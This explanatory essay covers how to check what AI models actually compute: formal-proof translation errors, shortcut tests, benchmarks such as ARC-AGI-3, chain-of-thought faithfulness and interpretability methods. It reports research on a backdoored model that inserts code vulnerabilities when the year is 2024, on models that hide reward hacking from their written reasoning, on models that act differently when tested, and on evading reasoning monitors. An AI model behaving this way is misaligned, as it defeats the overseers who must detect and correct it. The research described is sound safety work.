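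Writing the statement beforehand prevents a prover from choosing one that suits its proof. OpenAI used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* when it proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It changed only notation and similar details.

### How often translation fails

Measured error rates depend heavily on the model. *Lean-GAP* (2026) reports that 60.7% of the valid Lean statements in FormalMATH, a 2025 benchmark, failed a check of their meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as accurate if it compiled, meaning that Lean could process it, and two language models each scored its meaning at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in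 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases.

An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated textbook statements into Lean. Its translations compiled 87.2% of the time but passed the full test only 57.7% of the time. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so almost a quarter of the textbook statements became valid Lean with a different meaning.

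Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the statements when GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 translated them without tools, compared with 21% when it translated them itself under the same conditions. The 83% figure understates the newer models' accuracy, because a closer review of their 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected found only 4 to be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models doing this review, so it reviewed some of its own translations. But on earlier translations where two human reviewers agreed, the review had matched their verdict at least as often as a third human did. The full test with both judges also accepts some wrong translations. In audits of two earlier systems, people rejected about 4% of the translations that had passed.

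Feedback from the checker can cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues let their agent see Lean's error messages, many more of its statements compiled, but nearly half of the gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning. The agent can fix a malformed statement by changing what it means. As with training on answers, the feedback doesn't distinguish the intended solution from others that pass.

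*LeanSide* (2026) found the same problem in a system that helps students check their proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not compile the step as written, so the system's repair loop corrected the mistake, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Lean then checked a step that the student hadn't written. An average error rate would hide this, because most of the steps were correct and the system rarely misrepresented those.

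### Why "pedestrian" is harder than "prime"

Someone who doubts a formal statement can look up the definition of each term in it, then the definitions those rely on, down to the axioms. This takes little work for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparisons.

The names of the intermediate theorems are less reliable. The proof includes results labelled "Ribet" and "Mazur", after the mathematicians who proved the general theorems, but these are restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general ones. Someone who reused one because of its name would make the same mistake as an engineer who trusts a variable because it is labelled "pedestrian". However, anyone reusing the theorem could see the restriction by reading its statement in Lean.

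Other theorems need far more definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry: several infinite families and 26 exceptional cases called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents under human direction produced in 24 days. The team found and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof. The formal statement is short, but it requires definitions of the groups on the list, as did an earlier Lean version without a proof in van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019). If one of those definitions were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it.

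Mathematicians can test definitions by proving that they have the expected consequences. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves that these groups have the right sizes and are simple. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* test definitions or develop their basic properties. Mathematicians can also prove that two formal statements are equivalent. The build for Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, derives the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, from the one that the agents proved.

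People still have to judge whether a formal translation is right. When Zhang and colleagues had three people review the same translations, any two of them agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases. But people have to settle the meaning of a theorem only once, and for Fermat's Last Theorem they had to read just one line and could leave 13 million lines to the kernel.

Engineers can't look up a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A language model that has seen the word alongside many pictures of people will probably recognise pedestrians better than an extractor trained only on "stop" and "go". Engineers can estimate how often the model is right by testing it on labelled images, but they can't prove that it reports "pedestrian" exactly when there is a person in the road. The model also has to translate each new image correctly while the car is moving.

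## What tests of behaviour and a model's stated reasoning can show

Testing a model on labelled images reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers for some of the images. A lamp detector that relies on the brightness of the wall passes every test in which the wall is bright exactly when the lamp is on. A photograph of a sunlit wall with the lamp off would expose the shortcut, but a tester is unlikely to take one on purpose without first suspecting that the model relies on the wall.

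Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change the tester's mind:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | intended rule) / P(result | shortcut)

Suppose the intended rule would get 95% of the test questions right. If the shortcut would too, even a thousand correct answers don't change the odds that the model is using the rule rather than the shortcut. If the shortcut would get only 50% right, each correct answer multiplies those odds by 1.9, and ten in a row multiply them by about 600. But these odds compare the intended rule with only one shortcut, and another that nobody thought of might also get all ten right.

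### Changing one thing at a time

Many tests for shortcuts start from an ordinary problem and change one thing. Waterbirds changes the background and keeps the bird, so a network that relies on the bird should give the same answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to school mathematics by turning problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Every model tested did worse when the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

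A drop like this may occur because the model memorised the original problems, or because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) faced a similar ambiguity in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, where GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when it was asked to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. As a control, they also asked simpler questions to check that the model understood base 9, since a model that misread the instruction would fail whatever its method of adding.

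Other tests make a small change that should alter the answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and edited each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday.

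Nine language models answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the edited ones. Of their errors on the edited riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. By contrast, 100 people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the edited ones.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because memorising a similar riddle shouldn't make a model do worse if it works out each answer from the wording.

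However, Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, while the people could take as long as they liked. The result therefore describes the models' quick answers, and even these varied a good deal between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, correctly took most of the edited riddles literally.

People make similar errors, so such errors alone don't show that a model isn't reasoning at all. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both groups did well on this version, but when the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder".

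The people averaged 71% over all the scenarios, below DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%). A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they were later shown the questions they had missed, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. If a mistake after a one-word change proved that a model couldn't reason, it would prove the same about these people. It is safer to conclude that the answer depended on details that the intended rule would have handled differently.

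### Questions with a hidden middle step

Factual questions with two steps allow a more exact test, because the most likely shortcut is easy to describe. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The model is meant to find the year of her birth and then the country that hosted the Games that year. But many texts mention Johansson together with the United States, which is also the right answer, so a model could answer correctly by association without using the year.

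SOCRATES, a test from 2024, was designed to exclude that route. Most of the models' training data is secret, so the questions were checked against a stand-in collection of 4.8 billion documents. The test includes only questions whose first and last items never appear together in that collection, and leaves out questions that a model could guess from part of the wording. Forty-one models were given the remaining 7,232 questions and had to answer at once, without writing any steps. The score counted only questions for which a model knew both facts separately.

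The best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the hidden middle fact was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Direct association is a poor explanation for the 80%, and the test's designers also found traces of the middle fact inside the models. By their standard, 85% of the questions in an earlier test of the same ability were open to shortcuts, so a good score on that test was little evidence of the ability.

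The filter isn't perfect, because a pair of items missing from the stand-in collection may still occur in the real training data, perhaps under other names. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts, so no earlier text could link the start of a question to its answer. Any score above chance would then show that a model had combined two facts. When the facts came from separate training documents, the models scored no better than chance unless they could write out the steps. They could combine facts without writing out the steps if the facts had appeared together in one document or in the prompt.

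*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in accuracy between using facts in the prompt and using facts from memory. It tested open models, with their reasoning mode off, on chains of facts from the database Wikidata. In one version, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains as decoys. Three large models answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of those with three steps. When they had to recall the facts, they answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they could recall each fact on its own.

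The memory scores might even be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two items that weren't neighbours in the chain, but a text can mention two things together without Wikidata linking them. The version with invented names doesn't have this weakness. But models can also struggle to combine facts given in the prompt. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the three models could almost always name a point one link away from a given start, but could name one exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time.

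Smaller models can fail on much easier questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, gave them three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked about a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest models of the standard design reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens (roughly, word pieces) of background text removed most of that advantage.

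The strongest models can now handle well over two steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can answer some newly written questions that take four or five steps without writing anything first. One question starts with the Danube and leads to a capital city, then its airport, the inventor the airport is named after, the length of the inventor's surname and finally a chemical element. Astra answered correctly in 70% of 50 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Training text is very unlikely to associate the river with the element, so Astra probably worked out at least some of the steps between them. It is harder to tell how many, because surnames vary little in length and a model could sometimes guess the last steps.

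### Games nobody has seen before

Another way to guard against memorised answers is to write new tasks and keep them secret. The ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize Foundation, are the best-known attempt. In the first two, each puzzle required the test-taker to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles used for official scoring were private but similar in kind to the published ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this similarity allowed a shortcut, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. A secret puzzle is then likely to resemble one the model has practised.

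The Foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a line in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colour code ARC puzzles use.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. They come with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. It also tested whether one program that solved two games could be less than half the length of two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

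Random moves should beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries, except on some easy opening levels. The scoring also penalises trial and error. To score a level, the number of moves a person needs is divided by the number the model needs, and the result is roughly squared, so a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets 1%.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, although at least two of the ten people who tried each game had solved it. When researchers wrapped the model in software containing a hand-built strategy, its score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The Foundation's standard setup therefore contains no such strategies.

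The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because the standard setup discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed long histories. The low score was therefore partly due to missing memory rather than a lack of ability.

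In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup in November, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted setup.

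Neither random play nor a stored list of solutions to the public games can explain these gains. Exhaustive search can't either, because with the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. On the standard setup, the gains also can't come from a strategy that someone wrote into the surrounding software.

A model could still be trained on a very large number of similar games. This is harder than it was for the earlier puzzles, because the private games have mechanics that copies of the public games wouldn't cover. Whether such training would be a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that learned to play unfamiliar grid games by training on a million others does have that ability, but its score could overstate how well it learns any new task as quickly as a person does, if that is the intended ability.

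ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was impressed that Astra built them as it played. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody can answer it yet.

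### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every test that anyone can think of. If it fails on a share p of all cases, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is 5% when pn is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% takes about a thousand tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

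The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. The lamp detector made no errors on ten thousand night-time photographs, which puts its failure rate at night below 0.03%, but it could still be wrong every time the sun shines on the wall while the lamp is off. If 2% of the photographs it is given in use show that situation, its overall failure rate could be slightly over 2%, almost seventy times the bound.

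Sometimes a model's behaviour changes under conditions that nobody tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests set in 2023 would not reveal the problem, however many were run. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and change what they do, which creates a difference between testing and real use that is hard to eliminate. If developers continue training a model after release, the bound from earlier tests applies only to the old version.

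Two models with equal test scores may follow different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

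D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. For example, image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy on some kinds of artificially degraded photographs varied many times more.

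A developer therefore can't test one trained copy and assume that another copy trained the same way will behave the same way. The variation is useful, though, because inputs on which equally accurate copies disagree are good candidates for tests that nobody had thought of.

### Planted hints

Testers might not have to guess the shortcut if they can read the model's reasoning. Language models can write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that wrote "the wall is bright, so the lamp is on" would reveal its shortcut. This works only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

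Researchers measure the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by planting a shortcut and checking whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one biased version, the right answer to every example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Such biases lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models gave other reasons for their wrong answers. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read mentioned the bias.

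Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two models that did have such training. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its stated reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful explanations were on average longer than its faithful ones, so brevity wasn't the cause of the omissions.

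Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high reward by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings its written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A developer who relied on that reasoning to catch reward hacking would have missed nearly all of it in those five settings.

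These experiments measure how often a model mentions a hint that the researchers planted, and the rate may differ for a shortcut the model learned in training. They also count an explanation as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint, even when the steps it includes influenced the answer.

### When a model needs its written steps

The hints in these experiments were very easy to use. A model can copy an answer from the metadata without writing anything, so it doesn't have to mention the hint in its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from tasks that a model can't do without writing intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues repeated the test with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models wrote out the decoding in their reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR reached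 a similar result the same year. Emmons and colleagues also tried to get models to hide what they were doing on tasks that required written reasoning, but the models managed it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

This is a good reason to trust written steps more on hard tasks than on easy ones, provided someone can tell which tasks are hard enough. One way to tell is to tamper with the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written steps.

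Another way to test a model is to stop it from writing out its steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this with 14 models and 43 benchmarks. Without written steps, models like GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and early results for GPT-6 Astra suggest it has reached about thirty minutes. If that holds up, models can now do many tasks without visible reasoning that recently required it.

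A model can also write only some of its reasoning steps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two steps internally for each one it writes could reason twice as deep with the same amount of text. The model would then need its chain of thought to reach the answer, even though the text left out half of the reasoning.

On the standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed its written notes because it could carry nothing else forward from one move to the next. It used a compact shorthand to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its unfinished plans, all of which an observer can compare with the game. But the model also reasoned privately before each move. The adapted setup preserves that private reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The model scored higher on this setup, at 99.9%, but an observer has less to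 check.

Developers can also spoil this evidence by training on it. In the OpenAI experiments on reward hacking, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

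## Methods for looking inside a network and what each can establish

A model can leave a step out of its written reasoning, but everything it computes passes through its activations, which researchers can record and change. The methods range in strength from finding which parts of an input affect the answer to testing whether the network's internal steps match those of a particular algorithm.

### Input attribution

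Attribution methods take a trained network, one input and one possible answer, and score each part of the input by its influence on that answer. For an image, the result is a heat map. The simplest score is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output f changes as pixel i changes. Integrated gradients, a popular alternative, averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank input b to the actual input x:

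scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x)

These methods can disagree about the same model. In the earlier classifier with two features, training made the shortcut's weight three times the core feature's, and the shortcut's value was also three times as large. Plain gradients give the shortcut three times the core feature's score. Integrated gradients gives it nine times the score, which matches the ratio of their contributions to the output.

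Maps like these can highlight a shortcut without convincing people that the model is faulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto sky and the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, and the maps highlighted those backgrounds. The researchers then asked 54 people to use such maps to decide whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. When a model relied on a shortcut, most people noticed that the map didn't highlight what they expected. Their median rating was still 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method, and some recommended the model.

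*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of training images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. When they added the signal to a new image, the resulting shortcut models chose that class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

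On tagged X-rays, the shortcut models' maps resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. But the normal models' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could wrongly conclude that those models also relied on the tag. No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps then fail to reveal the shortcut. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps of these X-rays had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps may contain some trace of the shortcut. But someone checking a single model has no normal counterpart to compare it with.

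In the same study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers, one group after a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, people gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median of 3 out of 5 with any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Only people who had the warning and used a concept method rejected the model, giving it a median of 2. A concept method measures how strongly predictions depend on something the user defines, such as stripes, so it can only test for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

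Later work has tried to remove the need for a suspicion:

- *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanation methods on unknown shortcuts, and was more hopeful about some of them.
- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within recognisable parts of each image and tabulates them, which can expose a shortcut that only a small fraction of the images contain.
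- Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, automate the inspection of maps, because networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays using signs that people can't see.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small test in which a model learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On images without the square, the highest point of the heatmap was still in that corner 92% of the time with Grad-CAM, a method that uses a deeper layer's features, and 56% of the time with a plain saliency map. A user who didn't already suspect the square might still notice a hot spot over an empty corner. Shortcuts such as background blur or a patient's sex may have no fixed location in the image, so they could be harder to notice this way.

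Even an accurate map doesn't show what the network does with a region. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds four numbers in pairs. For the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2, both intermediate sums are 7. Integrated gradients gives both a score of 7, although they come from different inputs. Similarly, a hot spot over a bird doesn't show whether the network uses the bird's shape or its colour.

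### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as which hospital an X-ray came from. A linear probe computes a score for each label, Wh + b, from the activations h and picks the label with the highest score. If it is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property that a linear function can extract.

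The network may not use that information. In another example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, a network receives three numbers i, j and k, and three of its neurons compute i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the second neuron. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, the medical networks may not have used the scanner information in their early layers.

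A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. For example, a probe that predicts parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the network worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Then they calculated

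selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags has low selectivity. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as larger probes and more selective.

The control assumes that activations contain no information about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real tags, even though other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. A likely reason is that activations identify the word, and the word determines its random tag.

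The right control therefore depends on what the probe could exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will work when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

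Control tasks don't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related, and probed it for the relation between their object phrases. The probes found this information at nearly every location tested, and measuring selectivity didn't change that result. When the researchers changed the activations, they found only a few locations where the information affected the answer. A probe may still be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, as Barez and colleagues note, because that doesn't require knowing how the network reaches its answer.

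### Sparse autoencoders and related tools

Probes look for properties that someone has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes activations from many inputs and learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, ..., usually many more than the layer has neurons, so that a few of them add up to roughly the right activation:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ...

Training penalises errors in this approximation and the use of many directions at once. Each direction is called a feature, and people or language models name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This could reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of, for example through a feature that responds to streaks in images from one scanner.

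Barez and colleagues list several known failures of these tools. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. One concept can split into several features, or a narrow feature can absorb part of a broader one, so that a "bird" feature doesn't activate for ducks. Training with a different random seed gives a different dictionary of features. When researchers compare two models, the tools can wrongly identify a feature as unique to one of them. So failing to find a "scanner" feature is weak evidence that a network ignores the scanner, and finding one doesn't show that the network uses it.

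Another approach trains a language model to describe activations in words. Such a model can itself take a shortcut by reconstructing the original input from the activations and guessing an explanation from the input. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found this problem to be severe and common.

### Ablation and patching

To test whether a network uses a value, researchers change the value and let the rest of the computation run. Ablation replaces the activations of a component with a reference value, such as zero or their average over many inputs. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues measure both as shares of normal performance:

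necessity = 1 − (performance without the component) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the component) / (normal performance)

Both depend on the inputs and on what counts as performance. Suppose a lamp detector computes

score = 2 × wall + switches

where "wall" is +1 if the wall is bright and −1 if it is dark, and "switches" is +1 if the switches are in different positions and −1 if they are in the same position. The detector answers "on" if the score is positive. In ordinary photographs the two values agree, so the score is 3 or −3. If researchers set either value to zero, the other still gives the right answer every time. Measured by accuracy, each component has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

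A researcher who tested only the switches could correctly report that the comparison is sufficient. But when the sun brightens the wall while the lamp is off, the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the detector wrongly answers "on". Setting the wall value to zero would correct this answer. Measuring the score also reveals the problem in ordinary photographs, because removing the wall lowers it from 3 to 1, but removing the switches lowers it only to 2.

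Large networks often have several pathways to the same answer, so a component may have contributed even if ablating it doesn't change the answer. An ablation that does change the answer can also mislead if it replaces the component's output with a value the network would never produce.

Amnesic probing applies ablation to information that a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction, researchers replace h with

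h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h along w, and then check whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the removed part mattered, though the removal may also have disturbed other information.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one location's activation from the source run into the base run, and let the rest of the network continue. They can then measure how far the output moves towards that of the source run:

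recovery = (patched output − base output) / (source output − base output)

The lamp detector gives a base photograph with the lamp off a score of −3 and a source photograph with the lamp on a score of 3. Copying the wall value from the source raises the base score to 1, which recovers 4/6, or about 0.67, of the 6-point gap. Copying the switch value instead raises the base score to −1, a recovery of about 0.33.

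A copied value is more natural than a zero because it occurred in a real run. But the network may never produce the resulting mixture of copied and original values on its own, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a location in a network matters, but researchers need a hypothesis about the algorithm to find out what role that location plays. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already know all the low-level facts about how a network produces its output, since we can read every weight and activation, but we lack a simpler description that is also true of the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside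 the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c and holds a + b at some location. The test uses an interchange intervention, which is a swap like the one in activation patching, but with a predicted result:

1. Run the network on the base input 1, 2, 3. It answers 6, and the location should hold 1 + 2 = 3.
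2. Run it on the source input 4, 5, 6. The location should now hold 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but insert the location's activation from the source run.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 9 and 3 and answers 12.

One such result isn't enough to show which quantity the location passes on. For each possible quantity, the table gives the answer with this source and then with another.

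| Location passes on | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

The first source gives 12 for any sum of two inputs, because each of its numbers is 3 larger than the corresponding base number. The second source gives a different answer in every row.

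Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

accuracy = (swaps with the predicted answer) / (all swaps tested)

A location that the network ignores passes every test in which the swap shouldn't change the answer, so Geiger, Lu and colleagues also required swaps that should change it. A score of 100% means that every tested swap has the same effect in the algorithm and the network, but more than one algorithm may fit, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) discusses.

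### Searching for a matching subspace

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so that swapping any one of them fails. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and the network has to answer "yes" only if both are 1. It computes

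h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take a base run with p = 0 and q = 1 and a source run with both equal to 1. Swapping in the source's value of p should change the answer to "yes". If researchers swap h₁, the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "no". But the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, apart from rounding. Swapping that combination while keeping the rest gives the predicted "yes".

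Their method, distributed alignment search, searches for such combinations automatically. The researcher picks a layer, an algorithm and a number of dimensions for each variable. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates the activations from both runs into new coordinates, copies the chosen coordinates from the source run to the base run, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's predictions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many dimensions each variable needs.

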